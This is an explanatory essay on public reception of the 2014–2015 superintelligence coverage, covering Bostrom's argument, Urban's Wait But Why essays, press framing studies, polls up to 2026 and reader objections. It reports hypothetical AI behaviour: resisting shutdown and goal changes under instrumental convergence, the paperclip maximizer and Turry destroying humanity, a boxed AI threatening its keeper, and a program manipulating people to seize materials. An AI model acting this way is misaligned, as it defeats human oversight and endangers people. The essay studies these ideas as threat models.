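# How lay readers received the 2014–2015 media coverage of superintelligence

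## What did the public read about superintelligence in 2014 and 2015?

A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. None existed in 2014, but the idea was already old. In 1965 the mathematician Irving Good reasoned that machines with superhuman intelligence could keep improving their own design, and films had long portrayed intelligent machines as villains. Serious writing about the danger had few readers. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Brundage (2015) wrote that most earlier work had appeared in conference papers, edited volumes and a few books by journalists.

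From May 2014 to January 2015, a few famous people and one very popular blogger brought superintelligence to a mass audience. Articles, interviews and talks continued until the end of 2015. Most of this audience were lay readers, who neither researched AI nor campaigned on its risks.

### From the op-ed to Wait But Why

The first widely read piece was *Stephen Hawking*, an op-ed in The Independent on 1 May 2014. The headline named only one of its four authors. The others were Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They took their cue from *Transcendence*, a Johnny Depp film then in cinemas, and warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be humanity's worst mistake ever. They worried first about autonomous weapons, then about economic upheaval. In the long run, they wrote, the impact of AI depends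 on "whether it can be controlled at all". They compared humanity to people who are told that a superior alien civilisation will land in a few decades and reply that they will leave the lights on. A version was already online in April, when one blogger quoted it under the title *We should take Skynet seriously*, a reference to the machine enemy in the *Terminator* films.

That summer Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, a dense book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, did much to advertise it. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reproduced two of his tweets from 3 August. In one, he recommended the book and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In the other, he hoped that humans were not merely "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence",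 meaning the small program that starts a computer and then has no further use. Users shared or liked the first tweet thousands of times, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk*. By October Musk was asking governments to regulate AI. He said that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" compared with what was possible, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over*.

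Hawking's best-known sentence, that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", appeared on 2 December 2014 in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. Fewer people repeated his reason, which was that such a machine would redesign itself ever faster, while slow biological evolution held humans back. The interviewer had asked only about the new software that helped Hawking write by guessing his next word.

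January 2015 was the busiest month. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that Tegmark helped to found, published an open letter asking for research on keeping AI reliable and beneficial. Musk gave $10 million for such research, and Brundage reports that $1.5 million of it was to go to a centre under Bostrom. A separate letter that summer opposed autonomous weapons, and later accounts sometimes confuse the two letters. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit, Bill Gates said that he did not understand why some people were unconcerned. On the blog Wait But Why, Tim Urban published a long illustrated essay in two parts. The first part, *The artificial intelligence revolution* (Urban, 2015), appeared on 22 January and had 22,000 shares on social media by the time the second came out five days later, according to Ryan, who posted the link to the Effective Altruism Forum. People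 still quote the essay. *Quote of the Day* (2026), a post on a personal blog, called it "almost chilling" to read eleven years later.

### Bostrom's argument

Behind nearly all of this stood one argument. With Brundage's review as a guide, it comes down to six steps.

1. Machines may well reach human-level intelligence by the middle of the century, though it could happen much sooner or much later.
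2. Human level is no ceiling. Engineers can copy software, edit it and give it more memory and faster processors, and they can do none of this to a brain. Bostrom thinks the distance from a village idiot to Einstein is probably smaller than the distance from Einstein to a superintelligence.
3. Progress could become very fast once the machine itself does the research. Bostrom calls this an intelligence explosion. A single project might then get so far ahead of the others that it could achieve its goals on a global scale, whatever they were.
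4. Almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. This is the orthogonality thesis.
5. Very different final goals lead to the same sub-goals. A machine can do little towards any goal if someone switches it off, changes the goal or denies it resources, so it has reason to prevent all three. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.
6. Therefore, unless its designers choose its goals with great care, a superintelligence is likely to bring about a catastrophe, possibly human extinction.

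The third step rests on a simple formula. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort that goes into improving it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"). While humans do most of the work, effort rises slowly. Past a crossover point, the machine supplies most of the effort, and each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence, growth is exponential when difficulty stays constant, but only linear when difficulty rises just as quickly. The outcome therefore depends on how difficulty changes, and nobody had good data on that. Brundage found the book persuasive overall but thought it had not settled this point. He cited the economist Robin Hanson, who expected improvements to come from many places at once, with no single project pulling far ahead.

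The fourth step is easy to misread. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at achieving goals, so a brilliant agent could, without contradiction, want only to count blades of grass. He does not say that such an agent is likely, only that a clever enough machine would not necessarily arrive at decent goals by itself.

Bostrom's most famous illustration is the paperclip maximizer, which *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023) traces to 2003. A machine given the goal of making as many paperclips as possible destroys humanity, because people might interfere and their bodies contain usable atoms. The machine acts without malice and has not malfunctioned. Brundage gives a milder-sounding instruction, to keep people safe and happy, and quotes Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong on how a machine might carry it out: "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips".

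The technical term for the risk of a disaster on this scale is "existential risk", which covers both human extinction and a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

### How Urban retold it

Many lay readers knew the argument through Urban's version of it. His first essay described technological progress as a curve that keeps getting steeper. *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*, a post on the blog kottke.org, highlighted the passage that people tended to remember. In it, after decades of work, a computer understands the world as well as a four-year-old. Within an hour it has produced the unified theory that physicists have failed to find, and ninety minutes later it is 170,000 times more intelligent than a human.

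The second essay, on Wait But Why (2015), was about when superintelligence would arrive and whether it would be good for us. Urban began with the hopeful case, including an end to disease and ageing, and admitted near the end that the prospect of not dying tempted him to hurry. In between, he told a story about a small company that builds Turry, a machine that practises writing a friendly note to customers. The company gives Turry the goal of writing as many notes as it can, as well as it can. Its engineers break their own rule and connect Turry to the internet for an hour. A month later every human is dead, and Turry starts covering the planet with stacks of notes. Turry's goal never changed, but it had become intelligent enough to see that people could switch it off and that they were made of useful material.

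Urban wrote as a former sceptic. He tried to answer the questions he had once asked himself, such as why anyone would build a dangerous robot, why a robot would want anything, and why people could not just cut the power. He said consciousness was an important question but made no difference to the risk. He compared cutting the power to a spider's plan to starve a human by withholding webs.

Muehlhauser (2015), in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, went through both of Urban's essays almost line by line. Luke Muehlhauser worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit group that studied how to make such machines safe, and he agreed with Urban in general, which makes his corrections more telling. Urban had written that most models of the route to human-level AI had the machine improving itself up to that level. Muehlhauser questioned this, because he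 expected human engineers to do most of that work, with self-improvement taking over only near the end. He added that the sudden leap beyond human level was a minority view among the experts surveyed, and that Urban, in allowing ninety minutes for it, had ignored how much learning has to wait for slow events in the physical world.

Other corrections made the outlook more pessimistic. Urban had placed the worried thinkers on "Anxious Avenue" in a cartoon map, but Muehlhauser wrote that many of them were 65 to 85 per cent confident that superintelligence would lead to extinction.

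Muehlhauser's most useful correction concerned goals. Urban had written that an AI system's motivation is "whatever we programmed its motivation to be", and he gave satellite navigation as an example. Muehlhauser replied that most AI programs of the time pursued no goal at all. Siri, the assistant on Apple's phones, seemed to follow a long list of rules about what to output when. Programmers would need to give systems goals only as the systems became more autonomous, because nobody can write a rule for every situation in advance. Urban's wording was simple and memorable, but it left out that step and gave sceptical readers a premise they already liked, that the machine does what we program it to do.

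### What the headlines left out

Shorter formats lost more of the argument. For example, the word "robot" appeared in Pasick's headline, though neither of Musk's August tweets contained it, and International Business Times' *Elon Musk* told readers that Bostrom's book "involves a robot uprising". An uprising requires resentment, or at least a decision to turn on one's masters, whereas Turry and the paperclip maximizer are frightening because they make no such decision.

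The coverage also obscured Bostrom's argument about timing. He argued that safety work should begin long before the machines existed because the problem might take decades to solve. *Artificial intelligence* (Ingham and Mollard, 2014) included his remark to the news agency AFP that the threat was not immediate, but it opened with HAL and the Terminator. Many columnists, and perhaps many readers, thought the alarm was about existing computers. Brundage complained of numerous op-eds that claimed to debunk Musk and Gates by pointing out how limited current AI was, which Bostrom had never disputed.

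*The Philosopher of Doomsday*, the New Yorker's November 2015 profile of Bostrom, said the two sides had appeared "in caricature", partly because the debate had taken place on blogs and in the popular press, outside peer-reviewed journals. Headlines predicted either doom or a reprieve from it.

### Four newspapers in 2014

The best systematic study of the press at the time is Jones's (2015) master's paper from the University of Alberta, *Reading risk in online news articles about artificial intelligence*. Jones searched the websites of the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, the *Sydney Morning Herald* and the *Toronto Star* for the full phrase "artificial intelligence" in 2014. The search produced 340 articles. Over three rounds of reading, he discarded duplicates, film listings and passing mentions, and kept 105 articles that argued at some length about good or bad outcomes. In these he found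 three frames, meaning recurring ways of presenting a subject that suggest what the problem is, who causes it and what should be done.

The most common frame was competition. Articles about autonomous weapons and articles about lost jobs both used military vocabulary, and the opponent was usually China or a technology company, especially Google. Writers using the second frame, nature, covered self-driving cars, robot carers and falling in love with software (the film *Her* was recent), and asked whether machines were taking a place that belonged to people. They tended to list what machines could now do at the start and what machines could not do at the end. Jones called the third frame artifice. Writers using it drew on films, conjuring tricks and religion, and often switched from the abstract term "artificial intelligence" to "robot" after a few paragraphs. Jones found no positive reference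 to fiction in any of the articles. Even friendly writers used dark images. The *Sydney Morning Herald*, for example, described automation spreading through cars "like a helpful cancer".

A regular newspaper reader would have met AI far more often as a rival, a companion or a film monster than through Bostrom's central point, that a machine could do terrible harm while carrying out its instructions. That point fits none of those three frames, but it did get into print. A *Guardian* headline of August 2014 included the phrase "the paperclip apocalypse".

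Jones coded the articles alone, did not report how many fell under each frame, and stopped at December 2014, so his paper leaves out Gates and Urban. He concluded that the coverage pushed the public towards an anti-technology view, but he had no evidence from readers. His paper is more convincing as a description of what the articles contained, because he quotes from them generously.

News coverage of AI still rarely used the phrase "existential risk" in 2014 and 2015. Nerlich searched English-language news for the phrase together with AI and found over 2,000 articles since 2005, but the number began to rise markedly only around 2017.

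### What AI could do at the time

Lay readers judged all this against the machines they knew. The Independent op-ed listed self-driving cars, the IBM computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the phone assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana, which were the AI most people could try for themselves. In June 2014 a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old boy made news by supposedly passing the Turing test, in which a program tries to convince judges that it is human. Computers reliably beat people at chess but not yet at the board game Go, though Muehlhauser correctly expected that to change soon (Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016). Machine translation gave the gist of a text, but he thought it would stay worse than an average human translator for at least another ten years. Robots did badly in noisy, cluttered places. Tony Cohn, a professor of automated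 reasoning at Leeds, told AFP that they lacked the common sense to cope there and that full AI would not come in his lifetime.

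## How many people heard the warnings, and how many were worried?

Pollsters took up the subject within weeks of Hawking's BBC interview. They asked about worry more often than about what people had read, so the size of the audience for Bostrom, Musk or Urban is largely guesswork. The closest measure is a Monmouth University telephone poll of 1,005 American adults, conducted between 30 March and 2 April 2015, two months after the busiest month of the coverage. Seventy per cent had heard the term "artificial intelligence". Twelve per cent said they had heard or read a lot about recent developments in it, 53 per cent a little and 35 per cent nothing at all. The question covered AI in general, so someone who remembered only Hawking's sentence about the end of the human race could have answered "a little".

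### The first two polls

The polling company YouGov ran the first poll in December 2014. It reminded Americans of Hawking's prediction and asked whether they agreed that AI could lead to the end of humanity. Twenty-seven per cent said that it probably would and 50 per cent that it probably would not. Thirty-eight per cent of those under 30 agreed, compared with 17 per cent of those over 65.

Monmouth's interviewers asked people how worried they were that intelligent machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Forty-four per cent were worried (16 per cent very and 28 per cent somewhat), while 55 per cent were not too worried or not worried at all. Worry varied most with education, from 54 per cent of people with a high school education or less to 28 per cent of college graduates. Among people who relied heavily on technology in daily life, 36 per cent were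 worried, compared with 56 per cent of those who did not rely on it at all.

The age pattern differed between the two polls. In Monmouth's, over-55s were slightly more likely to be worried than under-35s, by 49 per cent to 42. Perhaps young people found Hawking's prediction easier to believe without worrying much about it, but this is only a guess because the two polls differed in many other ways.

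### Why the figures differ so much

The two polls used different questions, so their figures of 27 and 44 per cent almost certainly do not mean that fear rose by that much in about four months. YouGov asked what would probably happen, and Monmouth asked about worry. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of extinction should answer "probably would not" to YouGov and could reasonably answer "very worried" to Monmouth.

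How pollsters collected answers matters too. Monmouth's interviewers recorded "don't know" only when people volunteered it, and 1 per cent did. In YouGov's 2014 poll, 23 per cent chose neither "probably would" nor "probably would not". Many people in both Monmouth's 44 per cent and its 55 per cent may therefore have never thought about the matter and picked a side to be helpful.

CBS News' *60 Minutes/Vanity Fair poll* (2016), a telephone survey of 1,021 American adults from 5 to 9 February, included a question on whether human or artificial intelligence was the greater threat to humanity. Thirty per cent chose artificial intelligence and about two thirds chose human intelligence. Those who chose human intelligence may still have worried a lot about AI, since people build it. Asked for a word to describe the quest for AI, 53 per cent of respondents called it important and 15 per cent called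 it dangerous. The questionnaire was partly a joke, and one question offered a choice of refuges from a robot army, including Stephen Hawking's house.

In March 2016 the British Science Association announced that 36 per cent of the British public believed AI was a threat to humanity's long-term survival. Michael Szollosy, a researcher at Sheffield Robotics, reported the figure in Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) and complained that the association had not linked to the full survey. He compared the result with a European survey of late 2014 in which 64 per cent had a generally positive view of robots. The two findings are compatible, because a person can like robots and still think that AI might one day be a danger.

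In 2016, the share of Britons who saw AI as a threat to human survival depended on whether the question mentioned nuclear war. It was 36 per cent when nuclear war was not mentioned. YouGov (2023) has tracked a question in which Britons choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list that includes nuclear war, and in 2016 only 5 per cent chose robots or AI.

The same gap appears in America. In June 2025, 43 per cent of the people YouGov (2025) polled were concerned that AI would end the human race. In YouGov's August survey, 16 per cent put AI among the three most likely causes of extinction, and 55 per cent put nuclear war there.

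Small changes of wording seem to matter less than changes in the kind of question. After critics objected to an April 2023 poll, YouGov changed the question and ran it again on 1,000 people, with much the same result. In early 2026, YouGov left AI out of the question and asked about concern that "a technology" would end the human race. 41 per cent were concerned, close to the 45 per cent who said so about AI that spring. Because AI is a technology, the figure for "a technology" should strictly be at least as high as the figure for AI. The gap is within sampling error, but the similarity of the two figures suggests that such questions partly measure general unease.

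### Did the coverage make people worry?

In Monmouth's poll, people who had heard more about AI were no more likely to be worried. The share who were worried was 44 per cent among those who had heard a lot, 42 per cent among those who had heard a little and 47 per cent among those who had heard nothing. If the warnings of 2014 and 2015 had frightened the public, we would expect worry to be more common among those who had heard more. People who had heard a lot tended towards the extremes, and 35 per cent of them were not worried at all, but the sample included only about 120 of them.

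Some of the pessimism was also much older than the coverage. In 2015 Monmouth repeated a question from 1987, and the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good had risen only from 39 to 42 per cent. The share who expected more good than harm had fallen from 20 to 11 per cent, and most of that change seems to have been towards the view that AI would do equal amounts of good and harm.

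*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) searched more than three million *New York Times* articles, all those published from 1986 to mid-2016, and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was and marked which hopes and fears from a list it expressed. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the thirty years. This seems to conflict with Jones's view that the press of 2014 pushed readers against technology, but Jones kept only articles that argued at length about good or bad outcomes, and passing mentions of AI are probably optimistic more often.

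The share of articles about AI that expressed a fear of losing control of it more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s. This is based on only 231 mentions over the whole period, and a mention counted even if only one worker marked it. When Fast and Horvitz checked that rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marks were mistakes. They also trained a program on the labelled paragraphs and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. The fear of losing control followed a similar path there, which is some evidence that it was not confined to journalists. However, the general surge in articles about AI began in late 2009, well before Hawking or Musk said anything on the subject.

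The strongest evidence that the warnings had an effect comes from Twitter. Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, studied tweets from 2007 to 2018 using a theory of how a risk grows or shrinks in the public mind as people pass on news of it. They found that when Twitter users linked AI with risk, they mostly meant existential risk, and that this became popular after the last quarter of 2014. That timing fits Musk's call for regulation and Hawking's BBC interview, which both fell in that quarter. Neri and Cozman concluded that experts speaking in public had created this image of the risk, since there had been no actual disaster. But a tweet that passes on Hawking's warning may come from someone who believes it, doubts it or finds it funny, so the study is better evidence of what people talked about than of what they feared.

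Manikonda and Kambhampati (2017), in *Tweeting AI*, tried to separate ordinary users from experts. They collected about 200,000 tweets that 33,000 users posted in February 2017 under hashtags such as #ai and #bigdata, and compared them with the tweets of 9,851 people whose profiles suggested expertise in AI. By a program's count, both groups used more positive words than negative ones. The ordinary users' most common topic was the effects of automation on the future, at 37 per cent of their AI tweets, while the experts tweeted most about building AI systems.

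The paper's own numbers do not really support its most striking claim, that the experts were more negative than everybody else. The experts scored higher on negative words (0.60 against 0.25) but also much higher on positive ones (3.25 against 0.82). They used more than five positive words for each negative one, while the ordinary users used only about three. The study is also weak evidence about lay readers, because its ordinary users were not very typical of the public. The most common occupations in their profiles included manager, entrepreneur, consultant and developer, and few people outside the technology business use the hashtag #bigdata.

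### Worry without much interest

Some of the first reactions showed little concern. In 2014 James Hamblin, writing in The Atlantic about the warning in an op-ed by Hawking and his co-authors, said he already had a hundred thousand things to be concerned about and asked, "Do I seriously need to add to that a singularity?" (The singularity is a popular name for the moment when machine intelligence rapidly surpasses ours.) He did not dispute the op-ed's argument in that remark. Symons quoted it in *What's the big deal with artificial intelligence?*, on the bioethics site BioEdge, and noted that the op-ed had received only modest attention, although two major publications had carried it.

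Polls taken much later show that many people share the columnist's attitude. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported on a survey of 3,008 registered American voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. "Don't care" slightly overstates this, since a voter who named healthcare and housing costs could not also name AI, however worried they were. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, argued that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see AI's effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly.

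The 27 per cent matches YouGov's figure from December 2014. Both questions were about likelihood, but the wording and the population differed, so the match may be a coincidence.

When people think about AI, they seldom think first of extinction. In Britain in 2023, YouGov found that 17 per cent thought first of AI's apocalyptic potential, while 52 per cent thought first of everyday matters such as jobs. YouGov (2026) surveyed Americans from 31 March to 2 April and found that 18 per cent were very concerned that AI would end the human race, 45 per cent that it would replace human jobs, and 63 per cent that it would spread misleading fake video and audio.

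### From 2015 to late 2026

Only repeated questions can show a trend, and Monmouth University's is the one that goes back to the 2014–2015 coverage. In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, 55 per cent of the 805 adults it polled were worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race, up from 44 per cent in 2015. The share who were very worried rose from 16 to 25 per cent. This is more than sampling error would explain. The share who had heard a lot about AI nearly tripled, to 35 per cent, but those people were again no more worried than the rest. People had not become more pessimistic about AI in general, since the share who expected more harm than good was 41 per cent, compared with 42 per cent in 2015.

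Since April 2023, YouGov has been asking Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". That November, it put the question to 1,989 adults (YouGov, 2023). The business site MarketingProfs reported the result for late 2024 and noted that concern was higher, at 49 per cent, among people who said they knew a great deal about AI.

| Date of YouGov poll | Very or somewhat concerned |
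|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

Concern fell for a year or two after the excitement of 2023 and then returned to its earlier level, so it hardly changed overall during three years of very fast progress in AI.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that concern among liberals had risen from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in September 2026, while concern among conservatives had barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. An issue on which left and right had agreed was becoming partisan. Another YouGov poll from that September, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), also found a partisan gap, with 53 per cent of Democrats calling the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 per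 cent of Republicans.

Other polls that month produced the highest figures so far. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September after warnings about rogue AI agents, 73 per cent were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", 38 per cent of them very concerned. This figure isn't directly comparable with YouGov's 45 per cent from the spring, because it is much easier to be concerned that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival than that it "will cause the end". Some of the 28-point difference probably reflects a real rise, given what YouGov found among liberals, but nobody can tell how much from these two numbers.

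### What the polls leave out

People can worry about AI without accepting Bostrom's argument. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent were more concerned about AI agents doing so by themselves. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI acting on its own to harm people, so many evidently hold both fears. Monmouth's 2015 question did not distinguish between the two, and some of its 44 per cent may have had armed drones in mind.

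Answers that suggest little worry are just as hard to interpret. In YouGov's 2014 poll, 78 per cent of Americans thought that scientists would some day develop full artificial intelligence, and 50 per cent thought that it probably would not end humanity. At least 28 per cent of the sample must have held both views. More than half of the people who rejected Hawking's prediction therefore expected the technology to arrive, so they must have had some reason other than doubt about its arrival for thinking that humanity would survive.

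The *60 Minutes* poll asked about beliefs that might explain why people were or weren't worried, but the published results do not connect any of them with worry. Eight in ten Americans did not think computers could ever be truly alive, and 53 per cent thought computers would never be able to tell right from wrong. Sixty-eight per cent liked the idea of an off button on every AI device, while 15 per cent called it pointless because the machines would just turn themselves back on. Someone who thinks a computer will never know right from wrong might be reassured, because that makes it only a tool, or might find this the most frightening thing about it. Finding out which requires looking at what readers wrote in their own words.

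## What did readers object, and how do we know?

Most surviving responses from lay readers in 2014 and 2015 are in comment threads, so they come mainly from people who like arguing online. We can learn from them which objections these readers made and how they reasoned, but not how common each objection was, because the commenters weren't a representative sample of the public.

### The threads and their biases

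Two of the most useful threads are on MetaFilter, a site where members post links and discuss them. *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat* (2014), which began on 16 September, is about Bostrom's book, and *Anxious Avenue vs. Confident Corner* (2015), which ran from 12 to 21 February, is about Urban's essays. Muehlhauser thought Urban's essays were probably among the most-read introductions to the subject since a 2006 book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. In *Oxford professor thinks artificial intelligence will destroy us all*, Czapala (2014) posted a Vox article about Bostrom to a message board for electronics hobbyists, who argued about it for two days.

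*Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints six of the questions Hawking answered on Reddit in 2015, along with his answers. At least two of the questioners were not lay readers, since one taught AI and another had just finished a degree in it.

Comments under newspaper articles are harder to find, because saved copies often leave them out. SelfAwarePatterns' *Should we fear AI?*, an April 2015 post on a personal blog, gives a second-hand account of the comments under a Huffington Post article on the warnings. It reports that most commenters feared malicious machines like those they knew from films.

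Some of the comments were written after the 2014–2015 coverage. *Joseph's review of Superintelligence*, a sceptical review on the book site Goodreads, attracted comments for more than nine years. The first is from July 2015 and most of the others have no date, but one mentions GPT-3, a language model from 2020. A thread on the Straight Dope message board, *Stephen Hawking's dire warnings*, has no date either, but one participant mentions Donald Trump's decision on the Paris climate agreement, announced in June 2017, so the thread is too late to record a first reaction to the coverage. The 440 comments on Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment* are from September 2016. The blog had asked its readers to read an essay on AI risk and answer questions about it, and many of them already knew the subject well.

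People who write software seem to be heavily over-represented among the commenters. On MetaFilter in 2014, a member called saulgoodman said they were so sure because they were a programmer, and working on software every day demystifies AI. Having so many programmers probably makes the objection that computers only follow instructions look more popular than it was, because programmers see computers do this every day. The less educated and less technology-reliant people who worried most in Monmouth's poll probably wrote few of these comments.

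Sceptics also had more reason to comment than readers who found the argument convincing. In the 2014 thread, one member remarked on how eagerly and confidently the others dismissed a man who had studied the question for years. Some commenters dismissed work they had not read. The first reply to Urban's essays on MetaFilter called them too incoherent to read and offered an automatic summary that was 99 per cent shorter. A Goodreads commenter rejected Bostrom's book based on a lecture.

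Counting comments or votes would not help much in judging how common an objection was. One member wrote at least nine of the comments in the MetaFilter thread on Urban. Members can mark comments as favourites, but a two-word joke about what Kurzweil would do with immortality ("TED Talks") got 22 favourites, twice as many as the thread's most forceful argument against thinking machines.

### What each objection denies

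Readers rarely said which part of Bostrom's argument they were rejecting, but it is usually possible to work it out.

| Objection | What it denies |
|---|---|
| It is too far away | That machines may well match humans by the middle of the century |
| Progress will slow down | That a machine could improve itself far beyond human level |
| It would grasp what we meant | That great intelligence can go together with almost any goal |
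| It has no goals of its own | That it would seek survival and resources |
| It would cooperate | That its sub-goals would bring it into conflict with people |
| We could switch it off | That it could stop people from interfering |
| It is not conscious | Nothing, because the argument does not depend on consciousness |

### Goals and understanding

Some readers thought a machine could not have dangerous goals because it only carries out instructions. In *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat*, a member called serif pointed out that chess software had overtaken people without killing anyone or copying itself, because "it was only designed to play chess". Serif argued that a dangerous machine would require someone to spend billions on software that behaved like a film villain.

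Others reached the same conclusion from biology. A biologist whose question Tegmark reprinted argued that living things compete because they were selected for reproduction over billions of years, and saw no reason why a machine should be interested in reproducing. The blogger at SelfAwarePatterns made a similar argument, borrowed from the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, that emotions are programming animals got from evolution, so a machine without them would have no motive to take over the world.

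A member called koeselitz made the objection about instructions at length in *Anxious Avenue vs. Confident Corner*, but conceded that machines might become so complex that it would be easy to make a mistake in telling them what to do, which could be very bad if the machine ran a power station. Another member replied that this was more or less what Urban had said.

A few readers questioned whether "programmed" was the right word. In the same thread, someone said that deep learning systems, which are many-layered networks that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, already recognised cats in videos without being told about them. A commenter on the SelfAwarePatterns post asked whether people would be more likely to teach or evolve an advanced machine than to program it.

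The opposite complaint was that a superintelligence would be too clever to take its instructions so literally. On 13 February 2015, a MetaFilter member called From Bklyn found it silly that Turry, Urban's fictional handwriting machine, would still want to practise handwriting after becoming superintelligent, since "it would then be able to understand the reason it was programmed" and could reconsider whether the task was worth doing. From Bklyn still thought that people would understand such a machine about as well as a chimpanzee understands flat-pack furniture, and that we would then be finished.

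In 2016 a Slate Star Codex commenter called PGD made a more general version of this objection. PGD could not see how a machine could be superintelligent if it cared only about paperclips and no rational argument could change that. Another commenter replied that "intelligence" in this debate means only the ability to solve problems quickly and efficiently. PGD had suspected something like this, and said that the essay had done little to help newcomers whose assumptions differed from its own.

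It is difficult to hold both objections about the same machine, because one that can only follow instructions to the letter can't also look past them to their purpose. Readers who used both may have been thinking of existing computers for one objection and imaginary ones for the other. In 2017 a participant in *Stephen Hawking's dire warnings* said that even the best computers do what we say and not what we mean. The remark was about the limits of computers, but it is also a fair summary of Bostrom's worry.

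### Awareness

On 12 February 2015, koeselitz wrote, "Awareness is not a sum of calculations," and much of the thread became an argument about that sentence. In koeselitz's view, deciding to get out of bed does not feel like arithmetic, so a machine that only does arithmetic cannot be thinking. Others replied that thinking does not feel like electricity or chemistry either. One member pointed out that Urban had separated intelligence from consciousness, so the dispute was beside the point, but this did not settle the argument.

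Awareness mattered just as much to some readers who were afraid. On the hobbyists' board where Czapala had posted the Vox article, a member, ValeT, predicted that an AI would think of survival as soon as it became aware, and would see humans as its biggest threat because they could shut it off. ValeT and koeselitz disagreed about whether a machine could ever be aware, but both assumed that the danger depended on it. A Goodreads commenter who had worked for a machine-learning company made the same assumption and said a conscious machine "will not happen".

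### Cooperation and control

A member called LoopyByteloose answered ValeT on 20 August 2014: "It also presumes that superior intelligence means to dominate." LoopyByteloose preferred to think of intelligence as a source of leadership and vision. Another hobbyist argued that humanity, connected by the internet, was already the superintelligence and would hardly kill off its own parts.

The MetaFilter members who expected to survive were less sure that the machine would be helpful. One thought it would leave for space, where there is more energy and material, much as animals once left the oceans. Another asked why there should be only one superintelligence when there might be room for several. The claim that intelligence in itself makes an agent cooperative is the least developed of the main objections in these threads, and none of these members gave much of a reason for it. The most confident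 version came in 2017 from a Straight Dope participant, who expected the goals of AI systems to overlap with ours and thought that at worst they would keep us in comfortable zoos.

Readers raised the idea of switching off a dangerous AI partly as a joke. In September 2014 a MetaFilter member posted a story in which an AI locked in a box threatens to torture simulated copies of its keeper, then asks how the keeper can be sure of not being one of them. A member called InfidelZombie replied, "How about I pull your plug and we find out?" Audiences also seem to have raised the point seriously, though the evidence is indirect. A commenter on *Nick Bostrom's TED talk on Superintelligence is now online* described the off switch as a common objection, and noted that Bostrom had spent more than two minutes of the talk answering it and had also answered it in several earlier talks.

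More careful versions of the objection were about supervision. The SelfAwarePatterns blogger could not imagine people giving a superintelligent machine a task without first asking what it proposed to do and keeping some way to stop it. In 2016 a Slate Star Codex commenter, Loquat, wrote that a paperclip program would have to work out for itself that it could steal money for materials and hack into other factories, that people would object, and that it must therefore learn to manipulate them. Loquat found it implausible that the program could do all this before anyone noticed.

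### Growth and timing

Two MetaFilter members criticised the curve in Urban's first essay. Sing Or Swim noticed that the line shot upwards as soon as "the graph reaches the point where it's all made up". Another member, who had dropped out of a philosophy degree, tried to check the curve with physics. One of Urban's graphs implied that by 2100 a computer costing $1,000 would perform about 10⁶⁰ calculations per second. A computer can perform at most about 3 × 10³³ operations per second for each joule of energy it contains, so this one would need roughly 3 × 10²⁶ joules, about what the sun gives off in one second. The member mistook this amount of energy for the power the machine would use continuously, but was right that the curve can't continue for ever.

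This is a good objection to Urban's graph but a weaker one to Bostrom, who didn't need endless growth. Someone in the 2014 thread had already pointed out that a machine that thought as well as its designers but a thousand times faster would be alarming enough. A member called jepler raised a cleverer doubt. If people are right to fear building something more intelligent than themselves, a machine slightly more intelligent than people should share that fear and decide not to build its successor.

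Other readers thought superintelligence was too distant to worry about. On 16 September 2014 a member called shivohum observed that experts had long been promising human-level AI in twenty years, and concluded, "So I'm just going to worry about actual problems, I think." Joseph wanted to see a computer that could maintain itself before worrying about one that could improve itself. Commenters pointed out to him that Bostrom had never called the threat imminent.

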